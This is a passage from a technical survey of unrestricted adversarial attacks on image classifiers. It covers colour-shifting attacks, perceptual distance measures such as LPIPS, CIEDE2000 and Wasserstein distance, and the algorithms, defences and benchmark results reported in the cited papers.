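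The grid for red, green and blue (RGB) has 25 points in each direction, which makes 15,625 points and 46,875 adjustable numbers, about fifteen times the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Few colours repeat exactly in a photograph of 1,024 pixels, so using a single function restricts the attacker very little by itself. Most of the restriction has to come from two further limits.

One caps how far any colour can move. In RGB the cap is 0.1 per channel, or about 25 levels, three times the usual pixel budget. The other makes similar colours move in similar ways, so that if green becomes lighter, yellow-green does too. Laidlaw and Feizi would have liked a strict limit here as well, but it is hard to enforce during the search, so they add a penalty and minimise

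L_adv + λ · L_smooth,

L_smooth = sum over neighbouring grid points g and g′ of ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(g′) − g′)‖₂.

L_adv is based on Carlini and Wagner's logit gap, and λ is 0.05. The penalty has nearly the same form as stAdv's, except that the neighbours are similar colours rather than adjacent pixels.

The cap is more meaningful if equal distances between colours look equally large. This isn't true in RGB, where a step of 25 levels may be obvious for one colour and hard to see for another. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore prefer CIELUV, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness (L) and two for colour (U and V), in which distance roughly matches the difference that people perceive. Their attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 5.9% with RGB and to 3.0% with CIELUV. In the photograph they use for comparison, the RGB version has bright green blotches and the CIELUV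 version looks more realistic.

The best argument for CIELUV is how the pictures look, which Laidlaw and Feizi support with examples and the known properties of the colour space. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because two other spaces did better in a shorter run with 100 steps instead of 300. Attacks in CIELUV left the network with 4.4% accuracy and attacks in RGB left 8.2%, but YPbPr, a colour space designed for video signals, left 2.6% and a variant of HSV left 2.1%. The caps are also in different units for different spaces (0.06 of each channel's range for CIELUV), so a lower accuracy may only mean a looser cap.

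Laidlaw and Feizi also found that changes in lightness were usually less noticeable than changes in colour, which is the opposite of the principle behind the attack by Aydin and colleagues. Both can be right, because slightly darkening a whole picture looks like a different camera exposure, whereas distorting its brightness pattern bends the outlines of objects. Laidlaw and Feizi still had to restrict how their attack treats lightness. With a fine lightness grid, it sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple, so they used 16 grid points for lightness and 32 for each of the other two coordinates.

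Functional and additive changes together can produce pictures that neither could produce alone. Suppose an attacker may darken or lighten a greyscale picture by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. If two pixels start at 0.8, darkening can take both to 0.72, and the second step can raise one to 0.75. Pixel changes alone could not produce this result because the other pixel has moved by 0.08, which is over the 0.03 limit, and darkening alone could not because the two pixels would still match. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that such pictures exist whenever some pixel is brighter than the pixel limit divided by the darkening limit, which is 0.3 in this example. In their experiments, combining ReColorAdv with ordinary pixel noise made the attack much stronger but barely increased the LPIPS distance from the original, and sometimes reduced it.

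A simpler functional attack is Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE), which *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes as a colour filter made of straight-line pieces. The filter adjusts the three colour channels separately, much like the "curves" tool in a photo editor.

### Recolouring only what could be another colour

A recolouring function that depends only on colour must change a green car and a green lawn in the same way. People expect lawns to be green but accept cars in many colours, so an attacker who wants a natural-looking picture would rather recolour the car and leave the lawn unchanged.

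To produce plausible colours, Bhattad and colleagues' attack, cAdv, uses a network that other researchers had trained to colourise black-and-white photographs. The network takes an image's lightness, some patches of known colour called hints, and a mask marking where the hints are. cAdv discards the image's colours and recolours it with the network, adjusting the hints and mask by gradient descent until the classifier gives the target label. Because the network has learned to keep colours smooth within objects, the new colours tend to follow object boundaries.

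cAdv uses the colourisation network's uncertainty to select which areas to leave alone. For each pixel, the network produces a probability for every possible colour. The entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over many colours, as they may be on an umbrella, and low when they are concentrated on a few, as on a grey road. Bhattad and colleagues group the picture's colours into eight clusters, find the four with the lowest average entropy, and take 50 hints from them in their original colours. These hints keep the predictable areas close to their true colours and leave the others free to change. More hints generally keep the picture closer to the original, but with 500 the search became harder and the colours often looked unrealistic.

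With these settings, cAdv reached the target label for at least 99.7% of images on three ImageNet networks. Bhattad and colleagues took the test images from only ten classes, which they chose to be clearly different from one another. The same method can alter the output of a captioning model. In one example, it changed "stop sign" in a caption to "cat sitting".

Another version of the attack changed the weights of the colourisation network and gave it no hints. The colours were unrealistic, but they showed what the classifier responded to. Pictures aimed at the label "golf cart" took on a green tint, like the grass around most golf carts. When the target was "tench", a fish, the grey road under a car turned blue. Bhattad and colleagues take this as evidence that colour matters more to classifiers than they had thought, which fits the success of the HSV attack. The link between colour and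 target label was weaker in the realistic version, and they suggest another explanation for why that version works. Recolouring a picture without changing its lightness creates edges where only the colour changes. Such edges are rare in ordinary photographs, so a classifier may never have learned to deal with them.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues built their expectations about colour into their attack, ColorFool, as rules. ColorFool first runs a segmentation network, which labels the regions of a picture as wall, person, sky and so on. It treats four kinds of region as sensitive: people keep their original colours, vegetation must stay between green and yellow, and sky and water must stay between green and blue. Every other region can shift to any colour, so a fire engine may turn purple. The shifts apply to the two colour channels of Lab, another colour space modelled on human vision,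 and leave its lightness channel unchanged. As in the HSV attack, the program draws the shifts at random and allows larger ones as the trials go on, but it draws a separate shift for each region.

The rules reduce the attack's success rate only slightly. ColorFool changed ResNet-50's label for 91.7% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 94.8% for a version without the rules, which has no sensitive regions. It is less clear how much the rules improve the pictures. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues scored them with NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate the quality of a photograph. ColorFool and the version without rules both scored 5.24, and the original photographs scored 5.23. Yet the researchers write that the version without rules produces unrealistic colours. If so, NIMA cannot detect the fault that the rules are meant to prevent, and ColorFool's high score does not show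 that its colours look natural.

### Colours taken from real photographs

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected that ColorFool depends on its designers' intuition about which regions are sensitive, and that ReColorAdv and cAdv allow too little change to fool networks they were not designed for. Their attack, Natural Color Fool (NCF), uses a library of colour distributions taken from real pictures in ADE20K, a large collection of labelled scenes. The library has 20 distributions for each of 150 kinds of object and surface.

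NCF segments the picture, draws one colour distribution for each kind of region it contains, and blends them in proportion to the area that each region covers. It then changes the picture's colours so that their overall statistics match the blend:

x′ = T(x − μ_x) + μ_H, with T Σ_x Tᵀ = Σ_H.

Here x is a pixel's colour, μ_x and μ_H are the average colours of the picture and the blend, Σ_x and Σ_H describe how widely their colours spread and how the channels vary together, and T is a 3-by-3 matrix. With only one channel, T would be the blend's standard deviation divided by the picture's. If the picture had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the blend a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, T would be 1.5, and a pixel of 120 would become 1.5 × (120 − 100) + 60 = 90.

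NCF applies the same T to every pixel, so it is a functional attack in Laidlaw and Feizi's sense, and a fairly rigid one. Although the library is organised by type of object, the formula does not guarantee that the sky receives the colours drawn for the sky.

To find a damaging combination, NCF draws 50 blends and keeps the one that most confuses a substitute network. It then adjusts each entry of T by up to 0.2 in 15 gradient steps. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result. With the library, 57.6% of the images made on one network, Inception-v3, fooled another, VGG-19. Only 18.6% did when Yuan and colleagues removed the library and started the gradient steps from the original colours.

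### Which recolourings fool other networks

Yuan and colleagues compared six colour attacks on ImageNet photographs. The figures below are percentages of images that the tested network got wrong. The first column of figures averages the results over 32 pairs of networks, with images made on each of four networks and tested on eight others. The last two columns are for images made on Inception-v3 and tested on VGG-19, first in colour and then in greyscale.

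| Attack | Average over other networks | VGG-19, in colour | VGG-19, in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 11.4 | 26.7 |
| ACE | 21.6 | 24.1 | 30.8 |
| ColorFool | 27.9 | 31.8 | 31.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 29.5 | 19.9 | 34.4 |
| cAdv | 37.6 | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| HSV attack | 39.5 | 45.8 | 33.6 |
| NCF | 54.5 | 57.7 | 37.9 |

The HSV attack is the oldest and simplest of the six, yet only NCF does better on average. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they made images on ResNet-50 and tested them on the older AlexNet. The HSV attack succeeded for 77% of ImageNet photographs and ColorFool for 59%. They attribute the difference to the HSV attack recolouring the whole picture, including regions important for classification and regions where people expect particular colours. If they are right, limiting colour changes to keep a picture plausible also makes it less likely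 to fool an unfamiliar network.

Converting images to greyscale removes much of the attacks' effect. On greyscale images, cAdv raises VGG-19's error rate by about one percentage point and NCF raises it by eleven. But the network then misclassifies 26.7% of unaltered photographs, compared with 11.4% in colour. Laidlaw and Feizi reduced this loss of accuracy by training a network on greyscale images from the start. It reached 88.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, only four points below their colour network. ReColorAdv still cut its accuracy to 4.1%, because it can change lightness as well as colour.

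Defences that filter out noise are much less effective. Hosseini and Poovendran had predicted this, since a colour shift is smooth and leaves no noise for a filter to remove. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested rounding off colour values, median filtering and JPEG compression. Even after the most effective filter, the HSV attack and ColorFool succeeded for more than 60% of images on every network and dataset. For two pixel-norm attacks, filtering restored the correct label in around 70% of cases.

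Yuan and colleagues report that some filters even make NCF stronger. JPEG compression raised VGG-19's error rate on NCF images from 57.7% to 62.6%. But it also raised the error rate on unaltered photographs by a similar amount, from 11.4% to 17.4%, so it may simply have made all the images harder to classify.

Newer defences can fail in the same way. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) presents a defence for CLIP that assumes adversarial changes lie mostly in the fine detail of a picture. The defence kept 57.3% accuracy when the attacker pasted a small patch into a corner, because smoothing largely suppresses the patch, but only 3.7% when the attacker adjusted the colour curves of the whole picture.

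### Colour attacks since 2024

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) presents AdvColor, a colour attack that needs access only to a face recognition system's final decision. The paper also discusses AdvCF, which puts a coloured film in front of the camera instead of editing the image file.

The older methods also serve as baselines for attacks that use generative models. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) tests the HSV attack against twelve defences. The attack succeeded for 31% of images on average, compared with an error rate of 7% on unaltered ones. *NatADiff* (2025) found that NCF's images fooled other networks less often than its own generated ones, and attributes this to NCF being able to change only the colours of an existing photograph. Researchers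 also test robustness with random colour changes, without searching for the worst case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) shifts the hue by up to half the colour wheel in either direction, and in a separate test multiplies the saturation by between 0.1 and 1.9.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested three of the colour attacks on a harder target, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel noise. They used 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The HSV attack succeeded on 14.2% of them, cAdv on 30.8% and NCF on 92.2%, but study participants could tell that all three had altered the pictures. NCF often tinted the whole image strongly, cAdv mostly added distinct patches of colour, and the HSV attack tended to produce subtler greyish tones.

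## Replacing the pixel norm with a distance modelled on human vision

Moving pixels and recolouring each give the attacker one family of changes. Nobody can list every such family in advance, so a defence against the known ones may still miss others. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, propose to define the allowed changes by what people can see. Let d*(x, x′) stand for how different two images look to a person. The attacker may then use any image that satisfies

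d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*,

where ε* is the perceptibility threshold, below which people cannot tell the two images apart. The threshold may differ from picture to picture. This is the strictest meaning of "imperceptible", and it leaves out changes that keep the label but are easy to see, such as a sticker that covers part of an object.

Like Hosseini and Poovendran's Ω, d* exists only in people's judgements, so an attack needs a substitute that a computer can evaluate, preferably one with a gradient.

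### LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues chose LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), the distance that Aydin and colleagues used to score their colour shifts. Richard Zhang and four co-authors introduced LPIPS in 2018, after finding that the activations inside an image classifier are a good predictor of which pictures people consider similar. An activation is the output of one unit in the network. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of positions, with one activation per channel at each position.

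To compute the distance, a program runs both pictures through the network and records the activations of several layers. At each grid position it divides the list of activations by its ℓ2 norm, so that every list has length 1. Write ĝₗ(x) for the result at layer l. The program then divides by √(wₗhₗ), where wₗ and hₗ are the width and height of the grid, so that layers with large grids don't dominate. It joins the results into one long list,

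φ(x) = ( ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L) ),

and the distance is

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Suppose the network has a single layer with two channels and a grid of 2 by 2 positions, and the activations at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The first division turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the second halves them, and the distance is 0.14. If the activations had doubled to (6, 8), the distance would be zero, because the first division removes their overall strength and leaves only their pattern across channels.

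The original LPIPS also gives each channel a weight fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights, so their distances aren't comparable with weighted LPIPS distances. For most of their tests they take the activations from five layers of AlexNet, whose distances agreed best with people's judgements. The usual budget is 0.5, and the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2, because these activations are never negative.

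The main attraction of LPIPS is that it puts different kinds of change on one scale. Laidlaw and colleagues measured pixel noise, stAdv's bent images, ReColorAdv's recoloured ones and changes to JPEG coefficients on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. The sizes of the attacks differed vastly under pixel norms, but attacks that were about equally visible had similar LPIPS distances. A single LPIPS budget might therefore cover all of them if it is large enough. On CIFAR-10, images from four such attacks had an average distance of 1.13, more than twice the budget of 0.5 that they used to test classifiers on that dataset, so that budget probably excludes many of these images.

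### Two attacks within an LPIPS budget

The attacker tries to maximise L(f(x̃), y) while keeping d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. Here x̃ is the attacked image, f(x̃) its logits and y the correct label, and L is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the correct one.

Perceptual PGD follows the pattern of ordinary PGD. With a pixel norm, taking the best step and pulling the image back inside the budget are both simple. With LPIPS, the best step depends on how the activations respond to each pixel, and this information is in the Jacobian, J, a table with one row per activation and one column per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which that activation changes with that pixel value. For a small step δ, the LPIPS distance travelled is approximately ‖Jδ‖₂. If g is the gradient of the loss, the attacker has to

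maximise gᵀδ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η,

where η is the step size, measured in LPIPS. The solution is

δ = η · v / ‖Jv‖₂, with v = (JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

The inverse matrix directs the step towards changes that barely affect the LPIPS network's activations. Suppose two pixel values affect separate activations, the first ten times as strongly as the second, and the loss rises equally fast with both. The best step then changes the second value a hundred times as much as the first.

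For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, which makes inverting it impractical. Laidlaw and colleagues instead solve JᵀJv = g approximately with conjugate gradients, which only requires multiplying JᵀJ by one list of numbers u at a time, without building the matrix. To find Ju, they change the picture very slightly in the direction u and measure how the activations change. They then work backwards through the network to multiply the result by Jᵀ. They stop after five rounds.

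Pulling the image back is also approximate. The set of images within an LPIPS budget can have an irregular shape, and there is no formula for its nearest point. The program uses a version of Newton's method. It calculates the gradient of the distance, estimates how far the image must move against that gradient to get back inside the budget, and repeats. This usually takes two or three rounds.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) avoids most of this work by turning the budget into a penalty. It maximises

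L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the budget, so the attack can use all of it. Outside, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. If λ is too small, the image ends up outside the budget, and if it is too large, the penalty can outweigh the goal of fooling the classifier. The program starts with λ = 0.01 and runs a full gradient search. If the result lies outside the budget, it multiplies λ by ten and searches again, for five rounds in total. It then uses Newton's method to bring any image still outside the budget back inside.

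LPA was the stronger of the two attacks. The study's most robust ImageNet-100 classifier, which was trained on a faster version of LPA, labelled 72.6% of unaltered images correctly but only 2.4% under LPA. The best accuracy under LPA on CIFAR-10 was 9.8%. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own test, people judged 27% of the ImageNet-100 pairs at this budget to be different, so their description of the attacked images as imperceptible is too generous.

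They also found that LPA fooled classifiers on nearly all the images that were vulnerable to ℓ2 noise or stAdv, and on others. This is weak evidence that the LPIPS budget contains those attacks, because an attack that succeeds on almost every image will succeed on nearly all the images that other attacks can break, whatever kind of changes it makes.

### Which network measures the distance

LPIPS can use the classifier under attack as its network, which Laidlaw and colleagues call a self-bounded attack, or a separate network, which they call an externally bounded attack. They tested both on one ImageNet-100 classifier. On the same classifier, they also tested bisection, a second way of bringing images back within the budget, which searches for the edge of the budget on the straight line between the attacked image and the original. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack.

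| Attack | Network that measures the distance | Newton's method | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | The classifier itself | 49.7% | 43.3% |
| Perceptual PGD | AlexNet | 28.7% | 45.2% |
| LPA | The classifier itself | 53.8% | 39.6% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 2.4% | 4.2% |

The budget was 0.25 for the self-bounded attacks and 0.5 for the externally bounded ones, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. Even so, LPA was far more damaging when the distance was measured with AlexNet. A self-bounded attack has to change the classifier's prediction while hardly changing the activations that lead to it, whereas an externally bounded one only has to keep AlexNet's activations nearly unchanged. The classifier may also have resisted self-bounded attacks better because it was trained on them.

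Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the external version for comparing classifiers. Self-bounded attacks measure distance differently for each classifier, so the same budget can allow different changes. The table also shows that accuracy depends heavily on the details of the attack, since changing only the method of pulling images back moved it by up to 16 points.

### Colour differences that people can see

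A simpler approach compares the two pictures one pixel at a time, but measures each difference by how large it looks. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Bassett, Graves and Reilly, 2020) shows why this matters with three crosses on a pure blue background, each made by changing a different colour channel by the same amount, 0.2. The crosses' distances from the background in CIELAB, the colour space ColorFool also uses, were 3.0, 17.2 and 76.9.

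Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) give a similar example in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*. They added the same noise, of up to 15 levels, first to the green channel of a bright green square and then to its blue channel. Only the noise in the green channel was visible.

Their attack measures colour differences with CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination that corrects earlier ones, including plain distance in CIELAB. For two colours it gives

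ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H) ).

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma (colourfulness) and hue. The scaling factors S_L, S_C and S_H and the factor R_T come from large studies with people and depend on the colours. For instance, S_C grows with chroma because a given change is harder to see in a vivid colour than in a dull one.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, explain what the values generally mean:

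| CIEDE2000 value | What a person sees |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No difference |
| 1 to 2 | A difference on close examination |
| 2 to 10 | A difference at a glance |
| Above 10 | Different colours |

These values describe a single pair of colours. For a whole picture, Zhao and colleagues calculate ΔE at every pixel and take the ℓ2 norm of the results. For their 299 by 299 pixel photographs, a ΔE of 1 at every pixel gives a norm of 299.

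Their first attack, PerC-C&W, replaces the pixel norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with this total but keeps the slow search for the constant c. Their second, PerC-AL, avoids the search by alternating between two steps. While the network gives any label other than the target, the program moves the image towards the target label. Once the network gives the target label, the program reduces the colour distance until the network stops giving that label. The image crosses the boundary between labels many times, and the program keeps the successful version with the smallest colour distance.

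The attacks below all reached the target label for every one of 1,000 photographs. The sizes are averages.

| Attack | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm, in levels | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 |

PerC-AL halved the colour distance while doubling the largest change to any pixel value. It is less clear how much harder this makes the changes to see. A total colour distance of 114, spread evenly over the picture, is only 0.38 per pixel. That is already well below the visible range, so any benefit has to come from places where the change is concentrated. Zhao and colleagues say the advantage may be small when the changes are small, but they expect it to matter more when the network must be confidently wrong, which takes larger changes. When the wrong logit had to lead by at least 40, the total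 was 242 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 115 for PerC-AL.

Zhao and colleagues cite printed examples and the colour distance itself as evidence that their images look better. The distance evidence is partly circular, because their attacks minimise that distance and the others don't. The reported distances are also doubtful. Rony and colleagues checked the program against standard test values and found errors in its CIEDE2000 calculation, which gave wrong distances and gradients.

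Even a correct colour formula has a weakness in smooth, dull areas such as a grey wall, where Zhao and colleagues concede that their changes still show. To put more of the change where the picture is busy, they tried multiplying ΔE by a factor that shrinks as the variation between neighbouring pixels grows, so that changes to fine texture are penalised less.

Bassett and colleagues do something similar with an edge detector, but use plain CIELAB distance, which is less accurate than CIEDE2000 and much easier to work with. In CIELAB the best single step has a simple formula:

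x′ = x + α · w · g/‖g‖₂.

The program applies this to each pixel separately, moving its colour in the direction of its gradient g by a distance α, scaled by a weight w that is near 1 at an edge and near 0 in a smooth area. The attack is therefore about as quick as FGSM, but it limits changes in perceived colour instead of changes in raw pixel values.

### One attack for several distances

Each of these attacks suits a particular distance, and penalty methods such as Carlini and Wagner's are slow because the best penalty weight can differ by orders of magnitude from one image to the next. Rony and colleagues designed an attack called ALMA that adjusts the weight as it goes along and accepts different distances. It solves

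minimise D(x + δ, x) subject to c(x + δ) < 0,

where D can be the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, the CIEDE2000 total, LPIPS or another measure with a usable gradient. The function c is negative when the network's answer is wrong. It is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, divided by the gap between the first and third highest logits. Because of the division, a network cannot weaken the attack just by multiplying all its logits by a large number.

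ALMA replaces the constraint with a penalty P(c, ρ, μ), where ρ and μ control how steeply the penalty rises. After each step, the program calculates the slope of P at the current value of c and moves μ part of the way towards it. While the network is still right, μ rises, which gives more weight to fooling the network. Once the network is wrong, μ falls, which gives more weight to reducing D. If the attack has not yet fooled the network and ten steps bring little progress, the program also raises ρ by 20%.

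Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with attacks made for CIEDE2000 and LPIPS. The table gives the median distance each attack needed, averaged over three networks per dataset. Lower values mean a stronger attack. The distances are for whole images, so the thresholds for single colours don't apply.

| Distance and attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000: PerC-AL | 2.72 | 3.42 |
| CIEDE2000: Carlini and Wagner's method | 0.93 | 1.39 |
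| CIEDE2000: ALMA | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS: LPA | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| LPIPS: Carlini and Wagner's method | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| LPIPS: ALMA | 0.006 | 0.011 |

PerC-AL and ALMA ran for 1,000 steps, while Carlini and Wagner's method needed about 5,000 to 6,700. The errors in the original program probably account for much of PerC-AL's poor result.

ALMA fooled the networks at about a ninth of LPA's LPIPS distance on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on ImageNet. LPA is built for a fixed budget, so Rony and colleagues had to search for the smallest budget at which it worked, which may put it at a disadvantage. Still, accuracy under LPA can overstate how well a classifier resists small LPIPS changes.

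### The cost of moving brightness

Comparing colours pixel by pixel still gives a large distance between the shifted stripes and the original, because every pixel differs by a CIEDE2000 value of 100. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses a distance that accounts for where the brightness has moved.

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a material, like sand, and asks for the cheapest way to move it so that one picture becomes the other. Both pictures must first have the same total, so a program scales each to add up to 1. Let Πᵢⱼ be the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and Cᵢⱼ the distance between those pixels. The Wasserstein distance is

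d_W(x, x′) = min over Π of the sum over all i and j of Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ,

where the amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in x′.

A row of six pixels has a third of its brightness in each of the first, third and fifth pixels. Shifting the row one place to the right moves all the brightness by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 1, and every pixel changes by a third. A second row has its brightness split evenly among the left three pixels. Spreading it evenly over all six moves half of the brightness three places, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.5, but each pixel changes by only a sixth. The shift is therefore the larger change by the ℓ∞ norm and the smaller one by Wasserstein distance.

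To use this distance in PGD, the attacker has to pull each image back to the nearest one within the Wasserstein budget. Doing so exactly is slow, because the plan Π has an entry for every pair of pixels, more than a million for a single colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture. If w is the image after a gradient step, Wong and colleagues find the replacement image z by minimising

½‖w − z‖₂² + (1/λ) · sum over i and j of Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ,

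with the cost of the plan limited to ε. The first term keeps z close to w. The second favours plans that spread the movement over many pairs of pixels, and it forces the best plan into a simple form:

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ).

The program then has to find only one number αᵢ for each starting pixel, one number βⱼ for each destination, and a single weight ψ on distance. It adjusts the αᵢ so that the brightness leaving each pixel matches the original picture, then the βⱼ so that the brightness arriving matches the new one, and then ψ until the plan meets the budget. Wong and colleagues call this procedure projected Sinkhorn iteration, after an older method for computing Wasserstein distances. They also let brightness move only within a 5-by-5 block around each pixel, which cuts the number of pairs to about 25 per pixel.

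With a budget of 0.1, equivalent to moving a tenth of the brightness by one pixel, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. With a budget of 0.01, it fooled the network on a quarter of the images. Training on the attack raised accuracy at a budget of 0.1 to 76%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 80.7%.

These budgets are too small to allow the one-pixel shift that makes the distance attractive. Shifting the stripes by one pixel is a distance of 1, ten times the budget of 0.1, and so is moving a white digit one pixel across a black background. Wong and colleagues did allow budgets of up to 2 on MNIST, where the attack fooled an ordinary network on 94% of digits at a budget of 1.

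The attack may also be weaker than the budgets suggest. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested the projection with budgets of 0.5 and 1 and found that the true distance of its images was always well below the limit. The paper concludes that this error makes the attack substantially worse than it could be. The images are still valid because they stay within the budget, but a network that resists them may fail against a better attack.

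Proving that a network is safe within a Wasserstein budget is even harder. Many proofs start from a range of possible values for each pixel, such as 112 to 128, and follow the ranges through the network. But even a small Wasserstein budget lets the attacker move all of any one pixel's brightness into its neighbours, or move theirs into it. Each pixel's range then covers every value it could plausibly take, which is too wide for the proof to work.

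### Fooling the distance itself

CIEDE2000 and Wasserstein distance are fixed formulas, but LPIPS comes from a neural network, and adversarial images can fool neural networks. An attacker could therefore look for changes that people see easily but that barely change AlexNet's activations. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, CVPR 2025) states that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. It cites, among other work, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023).

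The results of Laidlaw and colleagues suggest the same. At the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, people judged 9% of the Perceptual PGD pairs to be different, compared with 27% for LPA. If LPIPS matched human vision, the two figures should be closer, unless Perceptual PGD left much of its budget unused. LPA may have been better at finding visible changes that LPIPS, computed with AlexNet, underestimates.

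One response is to build a distance that is harder to fool. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen proposed E-LPIPS in 2019. It relies on an ensemble of random transformations, so an attacker can't tailor a change to one fixed calculation. In 2023, Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed R-LPIPS, which they call adversarially robust, and LipSim, which they call provably robust.

A proof of this kind can start from a limit on how quickly the network's activations change. Suppose that changing a picture by an ℓ2 distance r never moves φ by more than r. If x̃ is an altered version of x and the attacker adds noise δ to it, then

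|d(x, x̃ + δ) − d(x, x̃)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The attacker therefore cannot make a conspicuous edit and then use a little noise to get a low distance. But the limit on the noise is itself a pixel norm, so the guarantee barely applies to bending or recolouring the picture, which can change pixel values a great deal. It also doesn't show that the distance rated the edit correctly before the noise was added, since a distance that rated all pictures as identical would also satisfy it.

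In 2025, Muthukumar and colleagues still described neural distances as vulnerable, citing all three hardened versions as support. For their own comparison they chose DreamSim, a neural distance adjusted to fit human similarity judgements, because they considered it the most accurate.

### Changes that lead towards another class

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the change without a neural network. They also differ in asking whether the change brings the picture closer to one that deserves another label. A change is "safe" if the true label stays the same and "unsafe" otherwise.

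For a picture x, they treat the direction towards any training picture of another class as unsafe, since moving far enough that way ends at a picture with a different label. Let x̃ be such a picture and u = (x̃ − x)/‖x̃ − x‖₂ the direction towards it. The threat of a change δ is

d_PD(x, δ) = max over u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (β · ‖x̃ − x‖₂) ].

⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance δ travels in the direction u. With β = ½, the usual setting, a threat of 1 means the change goes halfway to some picture of another class. Suppose only one such picture exists, at an ℓ2 distance of 10. A change of length 8 straight towards it has a threat of 8/5 = 1.6. A change of the same length at right angles to that direction, or directly away from the picture, has a threat of zero. On ImageNet the program uses 50 representative pictures from each of the other 999 classes, which gives 49,950 directions.

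In one example, they changed a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same very large ℓ∞ norm, 240/255. The change that turned the picture into another class had a threat of 3.16. The rose hip was still recognisable after random noise (0.82), motion blur (1.30) and a change in saturation (0.38). The change of class correctly scored highest, but a limit of 1 would exclude the blurred picture even though its label has not changed.

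In a larger test, they applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For unsafe changes, they used the differences between pairs of photographs from different classes. No ℓ∞ budget could include most of the corruptions without also admitting the unsafe changes. The new measure and DreamSim both could. However, replacing one photograph with another is easy to recognise, and the test does not show how the measure handles a small edit that changes the label, such as closing the top of a 4 to make a 9.

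The measure has practical advantages over LPIPS. The threat grows in proportion to the size of the change, so an attack program can bring any image within the limit by scaling the change down. The set of allowed images is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), which makes the nearest allowed image much easier to find.

Users can also adapt the measure to a particular task. If a program marks the pixels that belong to the object, the measure can leave out changes to the rest. In one example, this lowered the threat of a change to the background alone from 1.4 to zero and raised the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Another version accounts for how closely the classes are related, so that confusing two breeds of dog is less serious than confusing a dog with a fire engine.

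None of these versions measures visibility. The noise in the rose hip picture is obvious, yet its threat is below 1. The measure therefore suits attacks that only need to keep a picture's label. An attacker who also wants to go unnoticed would need a second limit.

Muthukumar and colleagues used such a pair of limits to retest robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual one, and then pulled the attacked images back within the new limit. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and XCiT-L12's rose from 4% to 17%. They interpret the increase as evidence that the new limit removes unsafe changes. But weakening a finished attack usually raises accuracy, whichever changes it removes, and they acknowledge that an attack designed for the new limit would often result in lower accuracy.

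## Dropping the bound: images edited or made by generative models

Every distance tried so far excludes some harmless changes or allows some visible ones. One response is to count an image as a fair attack if people give it its true label and see nothing wrong with it, however far it is from any original.

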